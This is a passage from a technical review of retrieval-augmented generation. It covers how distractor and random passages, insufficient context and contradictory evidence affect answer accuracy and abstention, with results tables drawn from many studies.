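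Refusals produced a similar gain for Llama-2 in an intermediate setting, which used chat formatting and 100 tokens but kept the old instruction. Accuracy rose from 54.7% with the gold passage alone to 68.9% with 14 random passages added. Of the model's wrong replies to the gold passage alone, 51.7% contained "NO-RES", although the passage included the answer. Dropping the instruction raised the gold-only score to 81.3%, and random text no longer helped.

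Mazuryk and colleagues report that compression was not the cause, because the effect persisted at full precision. Their full-precision scores for Llama-2 give that little support, since 14 random passages added only 0.1 points. A small gain also survived in one case, when Qwen2.5 rose from 76.1% to 78.4% under another revised prompt. This is consistent with refusals being the source, because the prompt again let the model decline, this time by replying "Unsure about answer".

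Mazuryk and colleagues did not use their revised prompts to repeat the test that added random text to real search results, so the 35% figure has no direct rebuttal. The same refusals and cut-off replies could explain that figure, since the original test used the same prompt. With the gold passage next to the question and a prompt that lets the model answer freely, adding 14 random passages lowered scores by 0.2 to 2.6 points. In tests by Amiraz and colleagues, a single hard distractor lowered scores by at least twice as much.

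### What happens inside the model

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, studied how distractors and random text differ in their effect on a model's internal state. Each layer of a language model computes a vector for every token in the prompt, and the final layer's vector for the last token determines how the reply begins. They compared these vectors for prompts with no passage, a relevant passage, a distractor or a random passage, using three models and four question sets. GPT-5 sorted search results into relevant passages and distractors, and the random passages were search results for some other question.

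Random passages moved the final vector furthest from its position with the question alone. The model abstained more often when the shift was larger. In the middle layers of Llama 4 Scout, prompts with random passages already formed a separate group. Prompts with relevant passages and prompts with distractors overlapped until much later layers and never separated completely. This fits the accuracy results, because a model can discount useless passages only if it distinguishes them from useful ones.

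The replies differed in the same way. These are the results for Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA questions that it answered correctly closed-book, in percent:

| Version of the model | Passage | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned | Relevant | 90.4 | 6.5 | 3.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | Distractor | 8.5 | 29.7 | 61.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | Random | 1.7 | 0.7 | 97.6 |
| Base | Relevant | 92.4 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
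| Base | Distractor | 79.5 | 15.8 | 4.7 |
| Base | Random | 89.4 | 6.8 | 3.8 |

The base model, which was not trained to follow instructions, mostly ignored the random passage and answered from memory. The instruction-tuned model almost always declined to answer. A distractor, meaning a passage on the right topic that lacks the answer, led the tuned model to a wrong answer about 30% of the time, compared with less than 1% for a random passage. Gemma's results were the most extreme. With a random passage, Llama 4 Scout still answered 38.8% of these questions correctly and Qwen3-Next-80B 33.9%.

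Relevant passages barely moved the final vector, even on questions that the model had got wrong closed-book. Yeh and Li conclude that retrieved evidence often fails to influence the model where it needs the evidence most. The accuracy figures do not fit that conclusion well. With a relevant passage, Gemma correctly answered 65.2% of the TriviaQA questions it had got wrong closed-book, so a small shift in the vector can evidently be enough to change the answer. The analysis also covers only one token and relies mostly on two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences that matter to the model.

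Yeh and Li also gave the models one relevant passage mixed with three distractors or three random passages. The internal state stayed close to its position with the relevant passage alone, and they conclude that models prioritise relevant passages effectively. Their accuracy figures suggest that the protection is partial. The table averages the points lost over the four question sets, and a negative number is a gain:

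| Reader | Right closed-book, 3 distractors | Right closed-book, 3 random | Wrong closed-book, 3 distractors | Wrong closed-book, 3 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 7 | 6 | 13 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 5 | 0 | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5 | 0 | 15 | −2 |

Distractors did the most harm on questions that the models could not answer from memory, which are also the questions people add retrieval for. On these questions, a model has to rely on the passages and can't check a wrong answer in them against its own knowledge.

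### Filtering passages and training readers

Researchers proposed remedies before anyone had measured the distracting effect. Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, found that even a strong retriever lowered accuracy on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions with unstated reasoning steps, and on Fermi, a set of estimation problems. Random passages lowered accuracy sharply.

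They tested two remedies. The first used a small entailment model to filter out irrelevant passages, which made the reader more robust without changing it. Such a filter can also discard a useful passage that supports the answer only indirectly, a particular risk on multi-step questions. The second fine-tuned the reader on a mix of relevant and irrelevant passages so that it learned when to use what the retriever returned. This improved overall performance, including on multi-step questions.

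Amiraz and colleagues extended the training approach by choosing irrelevant passages for their distracting effect. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B on 800 Natural Questions examples with five passages each. One training set used the retriever's top five results and another used the reranker's. In a third, the hard set, half of the examples combined a relevant passage with the four most distracting ones, and the other half contained only distractors.

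Hard training helped most when no passage contained the answer. On such questions from Natural Questions, the 8B model's accuracy was 32.0%, compared with 21.0% after training on ordinary search results and 12.8% with no training. Since the passages were no use, the model must have learned to answer from memory. This suits a system that may answer from general knowledge, but not one that should answer only from its documents.

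When a relevant passage was present, the 8B model did slightly worse with hard training than with the best alternative. It scored 3.4 points lower on Natural Questions, 3.9 lower on PopQA, and at most half a point lower on the other two datasets. It still beat the untrained model on all four.

The overall scores favour hard training partly because of how the researchers built the test. The table breaks down the 8B model's accuracy on Natural Questions by the source of the test passages, in percent:

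| Training passages | Tested on retriever results | Tested on reranked results | Tested on hard distractors | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 48.2 | 50.7 | 31.0 | 40.3 |
| Retriever results | 54.9 | 54.4 | 39.1 | 46.9 |
| Reranked results | 53.6 | 55.9 | 39.1 | 47.0 |
| Hard distractors | 51.8 | 50.8 | 47.6 | 49.4 |

Training with hard distractors raised scores by 8.5 points on the hard distractors but lowered them by 3 to 5 points on ordinary search results. Judging by the overall scores, hard distractors made up about half of the test. A system that mostly receives ordinary search results would have done better with ordinary training, at least with this model and dataset. Hard training helped the smaller model more widely, and on TriviaQA and WebQA it gave that model the best score even on ordinary results.

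Other studies disagree about how much such training helps. In *RAGShaper* (2026), search agents trained with the full method, which generates examples containing distractors, averaged 48.8% on exact match, compared with 33.8% for agents trained only on clean examples. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found that supervised fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-4B's scores in the presence of distracting text from 60.4 to 28.7 on MuSiQue and from 73.8 to 55.6 on MultiHop-RAG. Reinforcement learning with a custom reward kept the scores near their starting level, at 63.2 and 72.4. The effect of training therefore depends heavily on the method and examples, and a reader that has seen distractors in training is not necessarily more robust.

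### Whether reasoning models resist distractors

Most of the readers in these experiments are small models that answer without first working through the evidence. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (Zhang, Meng and Collier, 2026) studied questions that combine several facts. According to Hu and colleagues, it found that reasoning models were as accurate with noisy passages as with the gold passages alone.

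Other results also show small losses. In the VELD-QA tests described earlier, Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost only 1.9 to 4.2 points when their prompts included other pages alongside the gold ones. Hu and colleagues note that the noise used in *Lost in the Noise* lowered accuracy by only about 1% on SealQA, a set of hard search questions.

Their own results for fast-changing facts are very different. In a controlled test, distractors lowered the score of GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, by 6 to 37 points compared with giving it the gold passages alone. The loss was smallest when the distractors were only out of date and largest when they included fabricated pages with no visible source.

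Differences in the kind of distractor probably explain most of the disagreement. In a multi-step question, a distractor typically concerns a different person or place, so a model can reject it by checking each condition. An outdated or fabricated page can satisfy every condition in the question and still give the wrong value. Reasoning helps if the page's date or source reveals the problem, but a model given only two conflicting statements may be unable to determine which is true. The result of Zhang, Meng and Collier is therefore good evidence about distractors that can be ruled out from the text, but weak evidence about pages that can be rejected only with outside knowledge.

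## Answering when the evidence is insufficient

The tests in the previous section scored passages one at a time, but a reader answers from the whole set. Five passages can all be on topic and still omit the one fact needed to answer the question. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that the "Page Not Found" error is named after. A passage that places Room 404 at CERN is enough to answer it, while one explaining that the error can come from a mistyped address or a moved page is closely related but doesn't help.

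### The definition of sufficient context

Joren and colleagues define a question and its retrieved text as having sufficient context if and only if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. "Plausible" means of the right kind, so a question about a birthplace needs a location.

This definition of sufficiency does not refer to the correct answer, so a system can apply it to live questions that have no answer key, and an error in a benchmark's key cannot change the label. An entailment test is narrower because it checks whether the text supports one particular answer. If two people share a name and the key refers to one while the text describes the other, the text fails the entailment test but is still sufficient.

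A question that takes several steps can be answered from the text only if the text contains every step. For example, a passage stating that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born. It would if it also stated that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Text is harder to label as sufficient or insufficient when the question is ambiguous. If the question is what sport Mia plays, the text might describe a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball. Joren and colleagues call this text sufficient because it gives the answer for either Mia. The text can also be ambiguous. "Ali lives in Paris" does not establish which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence saying that Ali takes the train from Paris to Marseille does.

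### How reliable the automatic rater is

Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to label whether each context was sufficient to answer its question. They gave it one worked example and told it to list the smaller questions involved, answer them in turn, and then output 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. Its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 question-context pairs, or 87% without the worked example. Labels from FLAMe, a cheaper 24-billion-parameter rater, matched on 88%. FLAMe processed the text in 1,600-token pieces, and the whole context was labeled sufficient if any piece was, so this method could miss evidence spread over two pieces.

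With only 115 cases, the best rater's true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%. The cases also came from four question sets that did not include HotpotQA or MuSiQue, the two multi-step sets the rater later labeled. It marked 55.4% of 500 MuSiQue questions as having insufficient context, which is surprisingly high because the researchers used the part of MuSiQue meant to be answerable from the supplied passages. They cut the text to 6,000 tokens, but raising the limit to 10,000 made almost no difference. Some of the 55.4% are therefore probably rating errors, or cases where the dataset accepts an inference that the definition of sufficient context rules out.

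Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, built a harder test from pairs of sufficient and insufficient cases. They made the insufficient cases by replacing a needed passage with a distractor, deleting a needed passage, or asking a related question that the passage does not answer. They then asked a leading model to judge sufficiency, and it scored the sufficient case higher in 78.4% of pairs, where chance is 50%. This figure is not directly comparable with the 93%, but it suggests that near misses are difficult to judge.

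### What models did in 2024

The human labels avoid the problem of rating errors. These are the results on the 63 cases with sufficient context and the 52 without, in percent:

| Reader | Sufficient: right | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: right | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 9.6 | 50.0 | 40.4 |
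| GPT-4o | 82.5 | 4.8 | 12.7 | 23.1 | 61.5 | 15.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 11.1 | 3.2 | 9.6 | 53.8 | 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 | 3.2 | 25.4 | 9.6 | 55.8 | 34.6 |

The three large models answered well when they had the evidence. Without it, every reader abstained at least half the time, but Gemini and Claude still gave wrong answers in more than a third of cases.

When context was insufficient, the large models were right far more often on the larger question sets, which the automatic rater labelled, than on the human-labelled cases. GPT-4o correctly answered 61% of the MuSiQue questions that lacked sufficient context, and Claude 40%. The 35% to 62% range given earlier comes from these larger sets. The human-labelled cases were chosen to be difficult, which explains part of the difference, and mislabelled contexts probably explain some of the rest.

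Most of these right answers came from memory, but the pattern remained after Joren and colleagues removed questions that the model could answer closed-book. In some cases, the model combined a fact from the text with one it remembered. For example, one question asked about an actress's role in the television series *Married... with Children*. The context listed the actresses in a film but not their television roles, so the model had to recall the role. Insufficient text can therefore be useful, and a system that always abstained without sufficient context would discard many right answers.

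### Whether retrieval makes models abstain less

Joren and colleagues report that models abstain less often with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any text in the prompt makes a model more confident. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context.

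These figures do not show that retrieval makes models worse at recognising missing evidence, because models should abstain less when the evidence is there. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, a set of questions about current facts, where 77.4% of contexts were sufficient. A perfect reader would have declined to answer at most 22.6% of these questions, so an abstention rate of 18.6% is not by itself a sign of a problem. Gemma's 10.2% covers the whole set, while its 66.1% covers only the questions with insufficient context, and those may be harder.

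The prompt probably contributed too. The retrieval prompt included instructions to write an answer from the search results and end with "The answer is:", but no option to say "I don't know". The researchers gave the open model Mistral 3 7B that option both with and without retrieval. On MuSiQue, retrieval lowered its abstention rate from 29.8% to 11.8%, but also lowered its rate of wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4%. On HotpotQA, retrieval slightly raised its abstention rate and lowered its rate of wrong answers from 60.4% to 44.2%.

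*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) found that a single search made newer models abstain more. The researchers wrote 300 questions about features that the wiki for the video game Minecraft first documented after March 2025, and let the models search only the wiki as it stood at that date. One question asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The retrieved pages list leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer, which counts as a correct abstention. Qwen3 32B asserted that no such item exists, which does not count because the model could not have known that.

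The researchers tested 27 models, some with and without extended reasoning, which gave 40 configurations. On average, models correctly abstained on 17.1% of the unanswerable questions closed-book and 56.4% after one search. The increase was significant for 38 configurations. Models also attempted more of the 700 answerable questions, so they had not simply become more cautious. The table gives results for four of the models, in percent:

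| Model | Correct abstention, closed-book | Correct abstention, one search | Correct abstention, up to three searches | Answer accuracy, one search | Answer accuracy, up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0 | 83.3 | 76.0 | 69.5 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7 | 71.3 | 66.7 | 76.2 | 76.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0 | 70.3 | 52.7 | 73.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3 | 36.0 | 19.7 | 77.2 | 78.5 |

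A retrieved list of the other kinds of horse armor probably makes the missing information easier to notice. The prompt also told the models how to abstain, unlike the one Joren and colleagues used with the large models. All of the study's questions concern one video game, and it left out the largest commercial models.

Letting models search up to two more times undid part of the gain. Average correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose by less than a percentage point. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B declined to answer a question about an unfamiliar creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube. The extra text may be part of the cause, because retrieving ten passages at once also lowered abstention. Adding query rewriting and a reranker lowered average correct abstention across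 12 models from 54.7% to 49.8%, though few of the individual differences were significant. This fits the earlier finding that the highest-ranked distractors are the most convincing.

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) studied questions that no search could answer, such as who won the 2030 football World Cup or how many eggs tigers lay, in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. Across nine models, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Much of that drop came from Hermes3-3B, a small open model whose abstention rate fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average rate for the other eight models fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, though Kimi-K2's rose slightly.

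Retrieval does not reliably make models abstain less. When models have an explicit way to decline, one search can make them abstain far more, though repeated searching tends to reduce that benefit. Models still often answer without enough evidence. Even after one search, those in the Minecraft test failed to acknowledge that evidence was missing in more than 40% of cases.

Easy tests can hide this. In *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026), GPT-5 nano detected that evidence was missing on 94% of questions when all five documents were irrelevant. In the Minecraft test, where the passages were closely related to the question, it correctly abstained only 59% of the time.

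### Search agents whose index lacks the answer

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested agents on a search index from which they had deleted the evidence. For each question, they removed the gold Wikipedia articles and any other passage containing the answer. The search tool still returned its five best matches, so a failed search looked like a successful one. In two further conditions, the system prompt told the agent to answer "unknown" without supporting evidence, or the tool itself reported that it had found nothing reliable. These are the results for 257 Natural Questions items, in percent:

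| Agent | Ordinary tool: abstained | Ordinary tool: wrong | Ordinary tool: right from memory | Told to answer "unknown": abstained | Tool reports a miss: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4 | 69.6 | 5.8 | 33.5 | 99.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6 | 50.6 | 14.8 | 24.9 | 34.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8 | 35.0 | 35.0 | 11.3 | 1.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4 | 52.9 | 41.6 | 21.4 | 2.7 |

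The remaining runs ended without an answer. The wrong-answer rates are upper bounds, because string matching rejects some right answers.

The two strongest models almost never abstained with the ordinary tool. Many of their answers were right, as expected for well-known facts from Wikipedia, but the user could not tell which ones. The instruction to answer "unknown" did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. It lowered Opus 5.5's wrong answers by 2.3 points and its right answers from memory by 19.4 points. A company that wants answers only from its own documents might prefer the extra abstentions, but someone asking a general question would not.

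Telling Qwen3-32B that the search had found no evidence worked almost perfectly, but only because the researchers knew which questions had none. For a smaller Qwen model, a realistic detector based on search scores caught 16% of the unanswerable Natural Questions items when false alarms were limited to about 5%.

Telling smaller models to abstain has similar limits. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered 40% to 99% of the insufficient cases, and Qwen3-14B, one of the more cautious, also declined 27% of the sufficient ones. *LIT-RAGBench* (2026) reports that a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, also declined 12% of questions despite having enough information. According to *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), instructions to abstain work well when evidence is missing but not when it is misleading.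 *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) tests misleading evidence by replacing the right answer in a gold passage with a plausible wrong one. A sufficiency check would not catch such a passage either, because Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context allows the text to give a wrong answer.

### Selective generation

A better method would withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. Joren and colleagues do this by combining two signals. The first is the model's confidence in its answer. For open models, they sample 20 answers and ask the model five times whether each is correct. For commercial models, where so many calls would be expensive, they ask for the two most likely answers with a probability for each. The second signal is FLAMe's label for the context. A logistic regression turns the two into an estimated probability that the answer is wrong:

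P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁p + b₂u))

Here p is the confidence, u is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and the b values are fitted to examples. The system answers only if P(wrong) is below a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage (the share of questions answered) and should raise selective accuracy (the share of those answers that are right).

Suppose a reader answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If the threshold withholds 30 answers, 20 of them wrong, then 50 of the remaining 70 are right. Selective accuracy rises from 60% to 71%, but the user gets ten fewer right answers.

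Adding the sufficiency label improved selective accuracy by 2% to 10% compared with confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma 2 27B at the strictest thresholds and over 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro at about 70% coverage. A 5-point gain at that coverage means three or four more correct answers per 100 questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the label added nothing because its fitted weight was zero. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and the researchers think its confidence alone already identified most of the errors.

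The method leaves the reader unchanged. The researchers also tried training Mistral to abstain by changing the answers in 20% of its training examples to "I don't know". Its abstention rate on MuSiQue fell from 11.8% to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%. Other training methods do produce abstention, but models may then also abstain on answerable questions. In Thakur and colleagues' tests, training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer only from documents raised its correct abstention rate from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions.

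### Sufficient for which reader

Selective generation treats sufficiency as a property of the text and adds the model's confidence separately. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, 2026) instead defines sufficiency by how likely a particular model is to answer correctly given the question and the evidence it has, so the same passages can be sufficient for one model but not for another.

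To estimate that probability, they show the model the same question with different subsets of the evidence, sample several answers for each subset and record the share that are correct. They then train the model to predict this share before it answers. The prompt offers two choices, A to answer and S to seek more information, and the model's confidence is the probability it gives to A relative to S.

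On three-step MuSiQue questions, this training cut the Brier score of Qwen3.8-27B from 0.182 to 0.092. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, so lower is better. Rescaling the untrained confidence cut the score to 0.123, about two thirds of the improvement, without the new training. The method requires access to the model's weights, and the confidence applies only to the model and answering method used in training.

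Chen and colleagues argue against using the answering model to judge whether the passages are sufficient, because a model that gets credit for answers it remembers learns little about whether the passages support them. Their scorer, RINSE, uses only the question and passages to check whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model judges the passages sufficient when taken together. It ranked the sufficient case higher in 83.7% of pairs, compared with 78.4% for the leading model they asked directly, and took 36.5 milliseconds per question. RINSE suits systems whose answers must come from their documents, while the method of Li and colleagues suits systems that only need correct answers.

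A sufficiency check can also trigger another search. Rashtchian and Juan (2026), in *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG*, describe a Google product in which one model reads the retrieved text and a draft answer, lists what is missing and has the system search for it. In their example, a doctor asks about a patient's medications, diet and allergic reactions. The first search finds nothing on allergies, so the system tries terms such as "rashes". Google reports accuracy up to 34% higher than standard retrieval on factual questions, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sufficiency check. It also omits how often the system declines to answer when the documents lack the answer, which matters because repeated searching reduced correct abstention in the Minecraft test.

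## Passages that contradict what the model knows

A contradictory passage addresses the question but contradicts the model's memory, whereas the passage in the Bush example was accurate but did not address the question. A contradictory passage can pass a sufficiency check even if its answer is false, so the model still has to weigh it against memory. Following the passage produces a harmful flip if the memory is right, while ignoring it loses the benefit of retrieval if the memory is wrong or out of date.

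Ordinary searches return contradictory passages. *Toward Robust RALMs* (Park and Lee, 2024) gives examples from standard question sets. When asked how many countries belong to OPEC, the oil exporters' group, a model received one passage dated June 2018 that listed 15 members and another dated May 2017 that listed 14. It answered 15, from the more recent passage, and was marked wrong because the reference answer is 14. For the question "What is a 'Scotch Bonnet'?", the retriever found one passage about a sea snail and another about a chili pepper, and the name is correct for both. Contradictions in real search results often come from differences in date or meaning, and a benchmark may not record which answer is right. Researchers who want to measure the effect of a false passage therefore usually insert the error themselves.

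### How often models adopt a false value

For *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) collected 1,294 questions about drug dosages, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a passage that contains the answer. They then altered the answer in the passage to varying degrees. They multiplied dosages, records and news figures by ten different factors between 0.1 and 10, and shifted years by up to a century in steps of 20. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so that "Bob Green" became "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

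One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation in adults, which the reference page gives as 30 mg. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It switched to the passage's figure when that was 30 or 45 mg, but kept its answer of 20 mg when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

The table shows the percentage of replies from six models that matched the model's memory or the passage when only one of the two was correct. The left half covers questions where the memory was correct, and the right half covers those where the passage was. The remaining replies matched neither.

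| Model | False passage: gave its value | False passage: kept own right answer | Correct passage: gave its value | Correct passage: kept own wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3 | 58.5 | 90.1 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1 | 43.6 | 88.1 | 5.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0 | 38.8 | 86.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3 | 52.9 | 20.8 | 79.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 60.8 | 32.7 | 90.3 | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6 | 23.7 | 84.1 | 5.7 |

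All six models almost always accepted a correction and differed mainly in how often they accepted an error. The paper also reports a measure called context bias, which is 30.4% for GPT-4o. For every model, context bias is half the figure in the table, apparently because its denominator includes both kinds of conflict instead of only the false passages.

Whether false passages make retrieval worse than no retrieval depends on how common they are and how much the model already knows. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of all the questions correctly without passages and 94.1% with the unaltered passages. If it failed whenever both its own answer and the passage were wrong, its accuracy with altered passages would be 46.7% × 0.327, or about 15%. Retrieval would then lower overall accuracy once more than about 60% of passages were false. For a model that knew 90% of the answers and reached 95% with correct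 passages, that threshold would be only 8%, if it resisted errors no better than GPT-4o did.

### The size of the error and the model's confidence

The models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the truth, so plausible errors are more dangerous. A model is more likely to accept a dose 1.5 times too high than one ten times too high. An absurd error can even lead the model to the correct answer. GPT-4o said from memory that Ivan Rybovalov was born in Kharkiv, but when the passage gave the invented city "Simpsonsopolis", it correctly answered Simferopol.

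Models were also less likely to follow the passage when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its closed-book answer, which was available for three of the six models. For each 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the passage fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the type of question. The effect was consistent but limited, since even the steepest slope implies a difference of 45 points between no confidence and complete confidence. Models followed the passage less often when the prompt told them to use their own judgement than when it told them to rely strictly on the passage.

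Wu and colleagues used this signal to choose between the closed-book answer and the answer given with the passage. They converted each answer's probability to a percentile, because answers given with a passage tend to have very high probabilities, and kept the answer that ranked higher. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5% to 75.4% on a measure that gives equal weight to both kinds of conflict.

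Doubling the reported rates as before, the method cut the share of false values that GPT-4o adopted from about 61% to 21%, but raised the share of its own wrong answers that it kept despite a correct passage from 4% to 17%. It prevents about 39 errors per 100 false passages and adds about 13 per 100 correct ones. The method therefore reduces total errors only if false passages on questions the model knows are more than about a third as common as correct passages on questions it does not know. Wu and colleagues note that their test contains far more errors than ordinary retrieval would.

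Adding four more passages to the altered one also reduced the harm. In a separate run, GPT-4o's rate of adopting false values fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, perhaps because some of the added passages gave the true value. Claude Opus's rate fell less, from 28.7% to 23.7%, and its use of correct passages also fell, from 90.1% to 77.8%.

### When models keep to their memory

Earlier work had found the opposite tendency. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, showed that the same models could either accept a contrary passage or keep their own answer, depending on how the passage was written. They asked each model to answer questions closed-book and to give the background that supported each answer. If a model named Demis Hassabis as chief scientist of Google DeepMind, for example, ChatGPT would write a passage supporting a different answer, such as Jeff Dean.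 An entailment model checked that each text supported its answer. The researchers also dropped questions on which the tested model changed its answer after reading its own background, which left only answers it held fairly firmly.

When the researchers only swapped a name in the text, the models mostly ignored the change. In one example they replaced "Washington D.C." with "London" in a sentence about the capital of the United States that still mentioned the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answered Washington D.C. Larger models resisted more often than smaller ones in the same family. A complete passage written for the false answer had a very different effect. The table gives the share of answers that followed memory on PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works, leaving out the replies of "Uncertain":

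| Model | Both passages contrary | 1 supporting, 2 contrary | 1 supporting, 1 contrary | 2 supporting, 2 contrary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7 | 30.0 | 43.0 | 63.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9 | 50.3 | 65.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.6 | 34.6 | 58.4 | 65.1 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.0 | 21.6 | 58.4 | 62.9 |

When all the passages contradicted their own answers, the models almost always gave those answers up. With one supporting passage added, they returned to many of them, and GPT-4 kept its original answer half the time even when contradicting passages outnumbered supporting ones two to one. On questions about the most popular subjects, it kept its answer 80% of the time when the evidence was mixed.

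Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but leaning towards memory need not be a mistake when there is one passage on each side, because the memory is further evidence. ChatGPT leaned the other way, at 43.0%. The measure also doesn't account for whether the memory is true. ChatGPT answered 44.4% of the PopQA questions wrongly closed-book, and for some of those questions the contrary passage was accurate. For example, the remembered answer for who produced *The Cardinal* was Martin Ransohoff, but the contrary passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

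Wu and colleagues also changed single values, but GPT-4o followed most of the changes. A reader can seldom tell from the rest of a page on a drug or a speed-skating record that one number is wrong, whereas a passage with a changed city may still mention the Washington Monument, which identifies the original.

### Newer models

These studies used models from 2022 to 2024, and later work has mostly explained why their results disagree without solving the problem. In a 2021 study by Longpre and colleagues, models answered from memory 47% of the time after a name in the passage was swapped, while in the tests by Xie and colleagues, models followed the passage 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) attributes this gap to the quality of the evidence. The amount of evidence also matters. Chen, Zhang and Choi found in 2022 that models given 50 to 100 passages answered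 from memory less than 3.6% of the time.

The same paper cites tests by Sun and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that called for its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt contained a highly plausible contradiction. Most distractors cause a smaller loss, and GPT-5.2 is much newer than any model in ClashEval. ClashEval used different questions and scoring, so this result does not show whether newer models adopt false values more or less often than GPT-4o did. GPT-5.4-mini also lost accuracy when given outdated and fabricated pages.

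*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers measured how far a contrary passage moved a model. They also estimated how unsettled the model's memory was, using the variation in meaning across its sampled answers. A fact's changeability was the strongest and most consistent predictor that a model would resist the passage, ahead of the fact's popularity. A model therefore tends to keep its answer when that answer is most likely to be out of date.

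This is hard to reconcile with ClashEval, where models followed the passage more often when they were less confident, because a model should be less sure of a fact that can change. One possible explanation is that a model can be confident of an old value that appeared many times in its training data. ClashEval's news questions provide little evidence about this, because most concerned events for which GPT-4o probably had no older value. It answered only 8.8% of them correctly closed-book and 97.1% with the article. Avigad and colleagues found that embedding retrievers favour sentences containing the familiar answer, which also makes changed facts harder to retrieve.

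Researchers have had mixed success finding where a model chooses between its memory and a retrieved passage. In 2023, Yu and colleagues identified attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that promoted either the remembered answer or the one in the prompt. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. Adjusting one head is therefore not a dependable way to change how much a model relies on its passages.

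### A theory of help and harm for each word

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Theory for Token-Level Harmonization in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, try to predict when retrieval helps by looking at one token at a time. They treat a language model as if it first infers a hidden concept z, roughly the topic and pattern of the text, and then predicts the next token from it. The retrieved passages R share one concept, z*. The model's prediction for the next token x is then a mixture:

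p(x | R, prefix) = p(x | R, prefix, z*) × p(z* | R, prefix) + ∫ p(x | R, prefix, z) × p(z | R, prefix) dz

The prefix is everything written so far, and the integral covers every concept other than z*. The z* term comes from the retrieved text and the integral from the model's own knowledge, so the outcome depends on how much weight each gets.

The next step works out those weights. It uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P log(P/Q), which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as Q becomes a worse description of P. Let P_R be the distribution that a language model would learn if the retrieved passages were its only training text. Xu and colleagues define two quantities:

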